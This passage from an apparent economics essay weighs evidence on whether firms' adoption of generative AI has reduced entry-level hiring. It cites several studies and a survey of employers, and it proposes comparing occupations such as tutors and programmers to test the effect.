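Other research on firms is less gloomy. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which companies that adopted Copilot hired more junior software engineers, and the Danish research, which found no decline in early-career employment linked to adoption. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruitment leaders. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent said they had reduced it. Those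 employers might have been growing anyway, so the survey does not show that AI created the jobs.

Business buying has therefore probably reduced hiring of beginners at some firms that adopted AI, but it has not caused job losses large enough to stand out across the economy. If interest rates fell and entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI recovered while companies kept buying more AI, AI would probably not have been the main cause of the weak hiring. Comparing occupations would test whether business buying brings these effects sooner. Tutors and tax preparers depend on customers who can turn to a free chatbot, while programmers and call-centre workers depend on employers who buy AI. If tutors and tax preparers lost work first, consumers would have changed the labour market sooner than businesses did.
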